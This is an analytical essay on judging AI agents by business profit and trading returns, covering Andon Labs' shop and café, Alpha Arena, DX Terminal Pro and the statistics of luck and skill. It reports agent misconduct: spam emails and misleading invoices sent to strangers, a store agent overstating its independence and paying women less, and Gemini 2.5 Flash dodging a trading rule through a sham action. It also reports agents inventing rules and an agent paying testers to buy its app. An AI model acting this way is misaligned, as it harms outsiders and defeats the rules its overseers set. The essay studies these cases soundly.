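Staff halted the Qwen agent after recipients complained about spam, and later stopped the Grok agent. They voided all the invoices and disabled the accounts. The $12,350 is therefore the amount the agent requested, not the amount anyone lost, but the agents still did some harm. If each of the 2,797 emails wasted ten seconds of someone's time, together they wasted nearly eight hours, worth about $230 at $30 an hour. That is almost two-thirds of what the agents spent on goods and services.

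None of this lowered their profit, and it could easily have raised it. If two of the 50 people had paid the Qwen agent's average invoice of $247, the agent would have taken in $494. It had only $300 to spend, so it would have made a profit of at least $194 and won the contest. Money from a misleading invoice adds to a profit-based score in the same way as money from a satisfied customer.

The account's $300 limit did not restrict the billing either, because sending an invoice costs almost nothing. The agent billed strangers for about 41 times its starting balance before people read the complaints and switched it off. If staff had been slower to act or recipients slower to complain, the total could have kept growing.

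Andon Labs banned cold outreach in Make Me a Million-Bench. The ban probably made the businesses harder to run, because honest small firms also sometimes find customers by writing to strangers. The two contests therefore tested somewhat different abilities, and the results shouldn't be compared as if only the models had changed.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of two ordinary businesses, where they have had months to improve. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*, Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.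 It watches the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by email, phone and Slack. By August it was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right. After about four months, about $62,000 of the $100,000 was left, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (September 2026), which drew on a report in *Der Spiegel*. By then the shop had sold 800 items for around $25,000 and used about $26,000 worth of computing from Anthropic. That is about $31 of revenue and $32.50 of computing per item, before the cost of the goods.

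An online business that never starts costs nothing, but a leased shop owes rent and wages even on days when its manager does nothing. A manager can therefore lose money and still do better than one who did nothing. The $38,000 drop in the balance is also hard to judge because Axios reported that outside money would cover the shop's rent and operations for three years, so it isn't clear which bills came out of Luna's budget.

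As with the office shop, individual decisions are more informative than the total. Luna priced Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* at $48, although a label on the book listed it at $25. It planned to have no price tags, so that customers would have to ask about every item by phone. The staff ignored this and labelled the goods, though Luna still set the prices. Luna had also not managed to get permits for the awning and the shop sign. Felix Carson, an employee, thought a human manager would have got them long before.

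Luna did better in other areas. Local artists and traders sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop. Carson introduces them, and Luna negotiates the terms. A visitor told Axios that he tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie but couldn't get a discount. The agent in Anthropic's office would often have given him one.

The shop's website exaggerated how independent the agent was. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that no human had approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, its deals with artists or its changes to the staff schedule. It said it would turn to a "Board" when a tool broke or it faced a strategic question. It added that if the shop failed, the failure would be its own and not that of "a team of engineers pulling levers". But the shop's staff had to overrule Luna so that customers could see the prices.

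The dismissal of an employee in August shows how an agent and people can both contribute to a decision. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal steps under the employment contract. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

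Petersson thought the agent had not been more ruthless than a human boss, who would probably have acted much sooner. That fits the facts, and the agent's delay resembles the leniency that cost the office shop so much in discounts. But this is one case, and people prompted the review and made the final decision, so it doesn't show how an agent would treat staff on its own. Andon Labs formally employs everyone at the shop and guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

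A shop's profit can also hide unfair pay. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported in April that Luna paid women less than men. The lower wages would have made the shop's accounts look slightly better, while ordering too many candles, a much less serious fault, would have made them look worse.

### The café in Stockholm

In the same month, Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café, with the agent Mona in charge. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Petersson, the company's agents were hiring staff, managing supply chains and passing government labour inspections. These are real achievements for software, and profit does not measure them.

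Mona's orders were less impressive. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, so it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases, including some of the 6,000 napkins, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf visible to customers.

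The café has not made a profit either. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running it before GPT took over. Tuutti (2026) reported on 12 November 2026, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Earlier in the year, PYMNTS had reported in a headline that business was booming. The decline may mean that the novelty wore off, or that Mona failed to turn first-time visitors into regulars.

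*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary by technews (2026), reports that Andon Labs blames high rent and staff wages for the losses at both sites. The company also says that the agents' work improves noticeably with each new model, and it expects both businesses to become profitable eventually. But every other café in Stockholm has to pay rent and wages too. A café with fewer than ten sales a day would lose money under almost any manager, so it is more useful to ask why it has so few customers. To compare managers fairly, Andon Labs has started making "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business into a simulation so that different agents can continue from the same point.

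Willison objects mainly to the effect on people who never agreed to take part. Mona applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and enclosed a sketch that it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent it back for revision. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Willison considers it unethical to take up people's time this way and wants a human to check any action that affects outsiders.

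A fair defence of a single café is that new owners also send in bad drawings and order the wrong things, and that dealing with customers is part of a supplier's job. This defence is weaker for hundreds of cafés, because an agent can produce applications and urgent emails with almost no effort, while each one still takes up a person's time. Andon Labs now lets outsiders run businesses on Pion, the platform behind Make Me a Million-Bench, and concedes that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents. Its answer is to build strong automatic monitoring first. Willison's human check would protect outsiders more reliably but make the experiments less informative about how agents behave when nobody corrects them.

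### Choosing a score

Petersson and Backlund like to measure agents in money because, as they explained to Latent Space, such scores do not run into a ceiling the way ordinary tests do. An exam stops at 100%, but a business can always earn more. In the public businesses the difficulty was at the other end of the scale, where a ranking by profit mostly recorded who had spent the least. Other scores put the models in a different order:

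| Score for Make Me a Million-Bench | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$89 | −$203 | −$256 |
| Total revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Profit per dollar spent | −$1.00 | −$0.59 | −$0.91 |
| Average profit divided by standard deviation | −0.9 | −1.2 | −3.5 |

Revenue shows whether an agent can persuade strangers to buy something, which is a large part of running a business. But revenue is easy to inflate, since an agent that sells $20 notes for $10 will have high revenue until its money runs out. The GPT 5.6 Sol agent came close to this when it paid testers to buy its app.

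Profit per dollar spent relates the result to the money the agent put at risk. Fable got back 41 cents of every dollar and Astra got back nothing, so the top two switch places. But this measure is undefined for an agent that spends nothing, and it can favour tiny businesses. An agent that turns $1 into $2 scores better than one that turns $500 into $900.

Investors often divide average profit by its standard deviation, so that a steady gain counts for more than a lucky one. But when everyone loses money, this measure gives predictable losses a worse score than erratic ones with the same average. Fable's five losses give it a score of −1.2. With the same average but a standard deviation of $85 instead of $171, its score would have been −2.4.

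Harm to others can be subtracted directly:

net score = profit − total cost imposed on outsiders

In principle, an economist would want to deduct the harm to others from an agent's profit, which would give the Qwen agent a poor result even if a few people had paid its invoices. But the harm is hard to price. A charge of ten cents per unwanted email would take about $280 off the combined result of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents, and a charge of one dollar would take off $2,797. The experiment provides no basis for choosing between them. A fair calculation would also credit the agents with any benefits. At least one software developer publicly recommended the Qwen agent's report, which he had received free in exchange for agreeing to post about it.

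A simpler method is to leave profit unadjusted and publish the harm next to it, as counts of emails, false statements, invoices and complaints. Readers can decide how many unwanted emails a sale is worth without accepting someone else's price for them. Bottleneck Labs does something like this in its report. Operators can also ban clearly unacceptable actions, as Andon Labs did with cold outreach, and disqualify any agent that breaks the rule.

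The choice also depends on why the operator is running the test. A company that wants to hire an agent as a manager should deduct harm to customers, staff and suppliers, since it may have to answer for that harm. According to technews, Andon Labs initially wanted to know when AI systems would be able to acquire resources by themselves, because a badly aligned system could use the money for its own purposes. For that question, income from spam should count in full, since such a system might not avoid harmful ways of making money. But the cost of computing must be deducted, because a system can't be independent unless it can pay for its own operation. By this standard, Andon Market would have failed narrowly even if its goods, staff and premises had been free, because it made about $25,000 in sales and its computing cost $26,000.

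## Trading accounts: telling skill from luck

Trading accounts avoid several of the problems with judging an agent by how it runs a shop. People don't trade bitcoin with an AI for amusement, an agent can't raise its balance by sending spam, and every model can be given the same prices at the same moment. But luck affects trading results much more, because even an excellent trader has many losing months.

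### Alpha Arena's first season

The best-known contest of this kind is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. From 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the set-up. Every two to three minutes, software sent each model the same instructions, with recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account. The model could open, hold or close a position in any of six cryptocurrencies. It got no news and could not search the web.

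The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader gain or lose with a coin's price without owning the coin. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. The trader deposits only a fraction of the position's value. With 20-fold leverage, a $1,000 deposit supports a $20,000 long position in bitcoin, so a 1% rise earns $200 and a 5% fall would use up the whole deposit. The exchange liquidates, or closes, a losing position shortly before the deposit runs out.

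On 19 October, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went long on 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026. The position was worth about $67,000, more than six times the value of Claude's account, and tied up a deposit of about $3,350. A 3.8% fall in the price would have triggered liquidation, although Claude had set an order to sell before the price fell that far. Over the next 16 hours the software prompted Claude 443 times, and Claude held each time. The price then reached Claude's target of $111,000, and the position made about $1,840 before fees on a price rise of less than 3%.

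Only two models finished with a profit. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) used balances shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and noted that the contest's own website showed worse ones. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives different losses for the bottom four:

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, Protos |
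|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

A model that made no trades would have come third on either list. A week earlier, by 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. DeepSeek was at one point more than $13,000 ahead, but it finished with a gain of less than $500.

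### How long skill takes to show

Investors call the yearly version of average profit divided by standard deviation the Sharpe ratio, and they often use it to measure a trader's skill:

S = μ / σ

Here μ is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly returns. A trader who beats the safe return by 10 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

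After T years, the standard error of the average yearly return is σ / √T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which we can expect to come to

t = μ / (σ / √T) = S × √T

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they credit a trader with skill, because luck alone produces a value that far from zero only about one time in twenty. The expected t-statistic reaches 2 after four years for a trader with S = 1, and after one year for a trader with S = 2. At that point the trader has only a 50% chance of a t-statistic of 2 or more, and raising the chance to 80% takes about twice as long.

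Alpha Arena's first season lasted 17 days, or 0.047 years. For a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2, which is excellent, the expected t-statistic over that time is 2 × √0.047, or about 0.43. Such a trader would do worse than a savings account in about a third of 17-day periods. A trader would need a Sharpe ratio above 9 to have an expected t-statistic of 2 after 17 days.

Actual estimates are about as imprecise as the formula implies. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) calculated Sharpe ratios from simulated runs of roughly a year each. The 95% interval around a run's ratio was typically 3.9 wide, so if the measured ratio was 1, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 3.

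The thousands of decisions each model made don't provide much more evidence than this, because many of them concerned the same bet. Claude, for example, chose 443 times to hold its bitcoin. A trader with a small edge on thousands of unrelated bets would have a very high Sharpe ratio, and the edge would soon be detectable. Claude made only 38 trades all season, in coins whose prices tend to move together.

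### The best of six

Luck can also make a contest's winner look skilled. If six traders have no skill and their results are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the best can be expected to finish about 1.27 standard deviations above the average. By Protos' figures, the six models ended with $7,195 on average, with a standard deviation of about $3,450. Luck alone would therefore put the best model at around $11,600, not far below Qwen's $12,232.

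Suppose instead that one of the six had a Sharpe ratio of 2 and the other five had no skill. If all six accounts had equally large swings, the skilled trader would win a 17-day contest only about 27% of the time, compared with 17% if nobody had any skill. An unskilled trader could raise its chance of winning to about 29% by betting twice as much as everyone else. It would also be more likely to come last, but a headline about the winner doesn't show that. Nof1 found that Qwen consistently took the largest positions.

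In a blog post, *Zero alpha* (2025), Magnus Ross tested whether luck could explain the results. He simulated a trader who bought and sold the same six coins at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. When the best models had more than doubled their money, random trading would have done as well as the leader in about 10% of cases. That figure seems to be for one random trader. If six traded independently, the chance that at least one would match the leader is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The market then turned, and by the end Ross saw no result that looked better than random.

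Ross's comparison shows that the leaderboard can be explained without skill. It can't show that the models lacked skill, because a modest amount would have been undetectable after 17 days. Nof1 largely agrees. It had expected every model to do badly, warned that early successes might be luck, and said that one season could not establish a permanent best trader.

### Later contests

Nof1 ran a second round, season 1.5, for about two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded contracts tied to US technology stocks in four parallel contests, with $10,000 per model in each. One contest was a baseline, one imposed strict limits on losses, one showed the models how their rivals were doing and one allowed maximum leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that all 32 together lost about a third of their money.

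Grok 4.20 had the best result of the 32 accounts, a gain of 34.59% in the contest that displayed the rivals' standings. Luck alone would put the best of 32 about two standard deviations above average. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Grok gained 12.11% across all four contests, so it averaged under 5% in the other three. That is still respectable when most accounts lost money, but much less striking than 34.59%.

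The same effect appears across trading contests. According to a count by the blog Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, at least one model made money in each of 11 contests, but the median model made money in only two. If six unskilled traders each have an independent one-in-three chance of a profit, at least one of them will make money in 91% of contests.

A longer contest can at least show whether the early leaders stay ahead. Zhang and colleagues split their 57 days of real trading on the exchange Kalshi at 14 February, and results in the first period were a poor guide to results in the second. In the first, Grok 4.20 lost the least, 4.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast each lost more than 25%. In the remaining 23 days, based on calculations from the published balances, those two did best, losing about 7% and 5%, while Grok 4.20 lost 16% and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 20%. Grok 4.1 Fast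 may have lost less simply because it was trading less by then.

Bets on separate events can provide evidence faster than price movements, but they also require patience. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing forecasting agents, compares the squared error of an agent's probabilities with that of the market's prices. The standard error of the agent's average advantage over n events is approximately

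2 × |b − p| × √(q(1 − q)) / √n

where b is the market's probability, p the agent's and q the true one. Imagine an agent that always knows the true probability of events that are close to 50–50, while the market is always ten points off. Its average advantage is 0.1², or 0.01, and the standard error is 0.1 / √n, so it needs 400 events to reach a t-statistic of 2. Zhang and colleagues recorded 700 settled positions for six models, or about 117 each. That would be too few to confirm even this large an edge.

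### What a short run can show

Some of a trader's habits can be identified much sooner than skill, because they depend little on later price movements. Within days, Nof1 could see that Claude rarely went short, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often did. Qwen routinely reported the most confidence in its trades and GPT-5 the least, but neither model's confidence seemed related to its results.

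Fees are also known exactly. Protos reports that Qwen paid the most, $1,654, and that Gemini paid $1,331 on 238 trades. Qwen made only 43 trades, according to Sina, so it paid about $38 per trade, compared with under $6 for Gemini. Fees generally rise with the size of a position, so Qwen's positions must have been several times larger, which matches Nof1's own observation. The fees from Gemini's frequent trading account for less than a quarter of its loss.

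In trial runs before the season, fees dominated every model's results because the models kept taking profits too small to cover them. Nof1 then changed the instructions to require an exit plan for each trade and to encourage fewer, larger positions. It also introduced leverage and tied position size to the model's stated confidence. Some of the risk-taking in the contest therefore resulted from these changes.

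The trials also showed that a prompt's wording and layout could easily change a model's behaviour. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt explained the order. A model that makes this mistake sees a falling price as a rising one. Other models became indecisive when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. Both problems went away once Nof1 rewrote the text.

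In another trial, Nof1 told Gemini 2.5 Flash not to hold its positions more than three times in a row. The model's private reasoning included complaints about the limit. The model then issued an unnecessary new trading plan, which counted as a different action, and went back to holding. This followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose, and a profit figure would not have revealed it.

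Habits seen in one contest may not carry over to another. Azhang described the models' consistent biases as something like investing personalities, and Qwen's 43 trades in the earlier contest made it look like a patient trader. In season 1.5, which Grok won, Qwen traded 1,418 times and Grok 158. The market and the instructions had both changed, so patience may not have been a lasting trait of Qwen's.

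### Running the same model many times

Nof1 ran one copy of each model in its first season, so it could not tell how much two copies of the same model would have differed. Wang measured this by replaying three periods of the US stock market, from 2020, 2022 and 2026, to agents with $100,000 of simulated money. Across 91 runs of six models, two runs of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 period, the best and worst models' averages were only 8.7 points apart.

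To isolate stock-picking, the study also measures alpha, the return left after subtracting what a trader would get by simply holding the market or a popular style of stock. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the agents' picks did about as well as random stocks from the same industries. In 2022 the agents kept more than half their money in cash, which left them less exposed when the S&P 500 fell 18.6%. All six models lost less on average than the index that year, which could easily be mistaken for skill.

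A model tested on past markets may already have read about how they moved. When asked whether individual stocks rose or fell in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 75% of the time without being given any data. Wang therefore hid company names and dates in many of the tests.

Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, hid even more. Their agents saw rows of numbers describing unnamed futures contracts on unnamed days. Each agent had to build a program that predicted which contracts would do best, then use it in four rounds, each covering about a year of new data. Before each round it could stake part of a $10 balance on its predictions. A score between −1 and 1 for accuracy and originality determined the payout:

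payout = stake × score

A score of 0.05 on a $10 stake paid 50 cents. The balance was virtual and nobody bought or sold contracts, so the study's "returns" are game scores, not investment profits.

In two of the experiments, eight agents per model received the same prompt. Across both, Claude Opus 5.5 agents returned 20.2% on average, Kimi K3 agents 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol agents 2.2%. None beat the organisers' own prediction program, which returned 28.2%. The 18.1-point gap between Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 22.2) remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the 9.1-point gap between Opus and Kimi did not.

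Half of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything and finished at exactly 0%, so the other eight must have averaged about 4.4%. In one of the experiments, the agents that never staked anything had ended their turn while still building their programs, and nothing restarted them. A single run could have produced either kind of agent, and a reader who saw only a 0% return might have mistaken an agent that stopped early for a cautious one.

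A short record misled several of the agents themselves. They could test their programs on a practice period of about a year, during which the pattern in the much longer training data happened to reverse. Eight agents reversed their predictions to fit the practice scores. Of the 25 stakes they placed on reversed predictions, 24 lost, compared with 16 of the 714 other stakes.

Bencsik and colleagues calculate that a reliable comparison needs more agents than they had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one standard deviation, a test needs 17 agents per model when comparing two models, or 27 per model when comparing every pair among four. Adding agents averages out the luck of individual runs, but all the agents would still face the same market history. If a model happens to suit that history, all its agents benefit. Ruling out this second kind of luck requires tests in other periods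 and other markets.

### Live prices with simulated money

Running 27 agents for each of four models, with $10,000 per agent, would put more than $1 million at risk. Tests with simulated funds avoid this risk, and if they use live prices, the outcome can't be in any model's training data. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade cryptocurrencies and US stocks this way for 30 days in April and May 2026.

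The models' rankings by return kept changing. In four set-ups, pairs of models swapped places between 19 and 29 times. Rankings based on how well the agents used tools, memory, rules and teamwork had zero to eight swaps. Grok 4.20 had the highest return in the tool-use set-up despite having the lowest score for using tools. The skill scores help to locate faults, such as an agent that keeps requesting tools incorrectly. Their steadiness doesn't prove that they measure something useful, especially as another language model did part of the grading.

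*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models at live prices. In Bencsik and colleagues' summary, the results after 50 days show that strong scores on general tests do not predict how well a model trades. That may be true, but returns over 50 days are so noisy that hardly anything could have predicted them. Even a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2 would have an expected t-statistic of only 0.74 over that period.

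Simulated trading also leaves out the problem of finding someone to trade with. When Zhang and colleagues later tested four newer models with simulated funds, the software carried out every order. Their real-money agents often had orders rejected because nobody would trade at the price they wanted. On these exchanges, a contract pays at most a dollar, and the price to buy one is often two to five cents higher than the price to sell it. An agent that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 immediately loses 4%.

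Many projects now mix simulated and real trading. The successor to DX Terminal Pro, described in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), runs mostly simulated accounts alongside a few real ones. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) analyses 2,627 positions, of which only 483 involved real orders. For a small account in a busy market, a simulation that charges realistic fees should come close to the real result, and researchers can repeat it hundreds of times. They learn more from real orders in thin markets, where a simulation can easily include trades that nobody would have accepted.

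### What an anonymous market measures

Professional traders compete to find mispriced assets, so Nof1 is right about the market as a whole when it writes that its models faced "real counterparties trying to outsmart them". But hardly any of those traders had reason to care about a $10,000 account. Claude's 0.62 bitcoin was about 1/41,000 of all open bitcoin contracts of that type on Hyperliquid.

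A common rule of thumb, which Wang includes among the trading costs in his simulation, gives a sense of how little such an order moves the price:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

The trading volumes in Claude's prompt suggest that about 30,000 bitcoin traded on the exchange on an average day. If bitcoin's daily volatility was 2%, Claude's order would have moved the price by about 0.009%, costing it roughly $6 on a $67,000 position.

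Unlike a strong poker opponent, the market hardly reacts to a small trader, so a trading account mainly tests forecasting and risk control. Agents need both in many strategic situations, but a good trading record is weak evidence that an agent can bargain, spot a lie or deal with someone who has worked out its weaknesses.

Alpha Arena came closest to a contest between agents in season 1.5, when it showed the models their rivals' standings. An agent that is behind and cares only about winning has a reason to make bigger bets, while a leader has a reason to protect its gains. Grok won that contest with few trades, but Sina points out that the experiment can't show whether Grok was responding to the standings or to the market.

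Nof1 published the models' positions and exit plans, which could have helped an attacker. Anyone could see the price at which Claude's bitcoin position would be liquidated. But to wipe out a deposit of $3,350, an attacker would have had to push the price of bitcoin down by 3.8%, which would have cost far more than the deposit was worth. The same information would be much more dangerous to an agent trading an obscure token, whose price one determined person could move.

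## How much of the result belongs to the model

When a contest ranks Qwen above Claude, the result depends on more than the two models. Each model runs inside a scaffold and follows somebody's instructions, sometimes with people helping it. The scaffold alone can change a score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. In real shops, several things usually change at once. Anthropic's office shop, for example, got new models and new tools in the same few months.

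Every agent in DX Terminal Pro ran on the same model, so any difference between two agents must have come from something other than the model.

### From a user's instruction to a trade

DX Research Group (DXRG), a company that builds experimental crypto markets, ran the event from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Users deposited real ETH, a cryptocurrency, in 3,505 accounts called vaults, each with its own agent. All the agents used the same version of Alibaba's Qwen3. They traded 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them whose prices depend mostly on attention. From time to time, the token with the lowest market value was eliminated under the event's rules, and its holders were compensated with the leading token.

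Every swap cost 2.3%, so frequent trading was expensive. Someone who bought $100 of a token and sold it at an unchanged price got back about $95.45. Over the 21 days, the software called the model 7.5 million times, which led to roughly 300,000 blockchain actions and about $20 million in trades.

Users could set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for how often to trade, how much risk to take, how much to spend at a time, how long to hold and how widely to spread the money. They could also write strategies in plain language and give each a priority, but they could not place orders. About every five minutes, the software combined these settings with current prices, the vault's holdings and the agent's recent decisions into a single prompt. High-priority strategies outranked the sliders, and the sliders outranked low-priority strategies.

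Once the model had chosen to buy, sell or observe, software checked the choice against the vault's balance, the list of permitted tokens, and the limits on size and price. The software enforced the maximum trade size, but the slider for trade size was only text in the prompt. If the trade passed, the vault's contract carried it out on the blockchain. DXRG logged every step, so its staff could tell whether an agent had missed a trade because the model misread the prompt, the user's strategies contradicted each other, or the checks blocked it.

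### Rewriting the prompt

Barton and colleagues, who built the system, revised the prompt 24 times in the three weeks before launch. They ran trial agents and replayed 3,000 recorded situations to compare versions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning by the kind of reason given.

| Problem in pre-launch tests | Main change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
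| Agents justified sales with rules that nobody had written | Removed law-like wording; stated that past decisions were not precedents | 57% of sell decisions | 3% |
| Agents held back because of the fee | Put the fee next to typical daily price moves | 32.5% of decisions to observe | Under 10% |
| Agents dumped a token facing elimination, although holders would be compensated | Explained the payout before the falling price | 42.9% of capital invested | 78.0% |

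In the cleanest test, Barton and colleagues moved one sentence, which said that every trade cost 2.3% in fees, from paragraph 8 to paragraph 1. They kept the wording, model and market the same. The share of the agents' reasoning samples that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.

The team had also suggested roughly what percentage of turns agents at each activity level should spend only observing, and the model treated these rough guides as targets. Agents on the highest setting ended up trading in 8.3% of turns, compared with 10.7% for those on the middle setting. Replacing the percentages with comparative wording restored the intended order.

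All of this happened before launch, and the agents invented rules again in live trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, DXRG's follow-up of September 2026, reports fabrication in 13.3% of live trades early in the event and 6.1% three weeks later. These are shares of all trades, so they can't be compared directly with the 3% in the tests, which was a share of sales only. The rate among decisions to observe stayed between 41% and 54%.

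The tests clearly show that the scaffold affects what an agent does, but they are weaker evidence that the model matters less than the scaffold. Qwen3 overreacted to the first paragraph of the prompt, which is a weakness of the model as well as a fault in the prompt. Another model might have given the fee the same weight in either position. The event used only one model, so nobody can say how much a different one would have changed the result.

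### Two success rates

DXRG's best-known figure for the event, that 99.9% of transactions settled successfully, counts only trades that had already passed the checks. Suppose agents propose 1,000 trades, the checks reject 300, and 699 of the other 700 settle. The settlement rate is 99.9%, but only 69.9% of the proposed trades settled. The figure also doesn't measure whether trades were wise, since a bad purchase can settle successfully. The follow-up describes the figure as internal and from a single source.

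A separate internal test of turning orders into correct crypto transactions did vary both model and scaffold. Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time and Claude 4.6 succeeded 96% of the time. With DXRG's improvements to the scaffold, the rate for the newer model family rose to 99.9%.

For every 1,000 attempts, upgrading the model from Claude 4 to 4.6 removed 90 failures, and the better scaffold removed another 39. The model removed more failures, but the scaffold removed a larger share of those it faced: nearly all, compared with about two-thirds for the model. There is no result for Claude 4 in the new scaffold. If it had also reached 99.9% there, the model upgrade would have been unnecessary, whereas if it had reached only 90%, the scaffold's success would have depended on having a good model.

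### Two fleets over six months

The median vault returned 49.2% of what its owner had put in, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Yet together, users withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited. Both can be true if large depositors lost proportionally less than small ones, or took out money that their agents had never spent.

The sliders largely worked as intended. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of turns, and those on the highest traded in 16.8%. The trade-size setting moved typical spending from about 2% to about 95% of the available ETH. Two owners could therefore get very different results from the same model in the same week.

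Some owners' instructions also seem to have been better than others'. Barton and colleagues found that owners who specified exit conditions or changes of settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to outperform. Of the 87 owners who configured their agents without using the chat, 41% made a profit. But owners wrote their own instructions rather than being assigned them at random, and those who write precise instructions may also be more experienced traders or choose better moments to withdraw.

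DXRG's second fleet traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, mostly with a newer Qwen model. The follow-up covers 8 June to 15 August 2026, when between 91 and 117 agents were active at a time. Most of them traded $10,000 of simulated money at live prices. The simulation charged no funding costs and assumed that every order went through at the current price, which makes the results look better. Six of 19 users traded real money, in 5,035 completed orders of $14 to $2,000. The "six months" of the two fleets therefore include three weeks when every vault held real money, a gap in the spring, and ten weeks when few accounts held real money.

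Even so, the second fleet lost money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* compares it with ordinary Hyperliquid traders in mid-August. The agents profited on 41% of their completed trades and the human traders on 50%. Only 15% of agents were ahead for the week, against 53% of the human accounts. DXRG found no sign that the agents in either fleet could predict whether prices would rise or fall.

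User settings again had a strong influence on risk. Each step up on the risk slider added about 0.4 to an agent's leverage. Volatility hardly affected leverage. When the researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by recent price volatility, the median leverage was five-fold in every group, even though the most volatile group was almost six times as volatile as the calmest. Agents that combined a momentum strategy, which buys what has been rising, with the highest trading frequency held only about 11% of all positions but 128 of the 205 that the exchange liquidated.

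The best evidence of a scaffold effect in the second fleet is that agents favored the coins listed in their prompt, which showed the three that had risen most. Agents picked the third-ranked coin 290 times and the fourth-ranked coin, which was not listed, 160 times. The two coins were in nearly the same market position, so the cut-off works almost like a randomized experiment. DXRG estimates that being listed made a coin 1.75 times as likely to be chosen.

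Asking the model to think about risk was less effective. Agents stated how far the price could move before liquidation in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes and had more liquidations than agents that did not state it. An automatic order to sell at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average position by 0.39% of its value, but the fleet still would not have been profitable.

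### Thousands of copies are not thousands of trials

On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not message each other, but each purchase raised the volume and momentum that other agents saw in their next prompt, and every agent used the same model to interpret those numbers. In the largest rush to sell, of a token called POOPCOIN, there were 438 sales with a median gap of 9.5 seconds.

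This matters for what the event can prove. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the variance of the average of N agents' errors as

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

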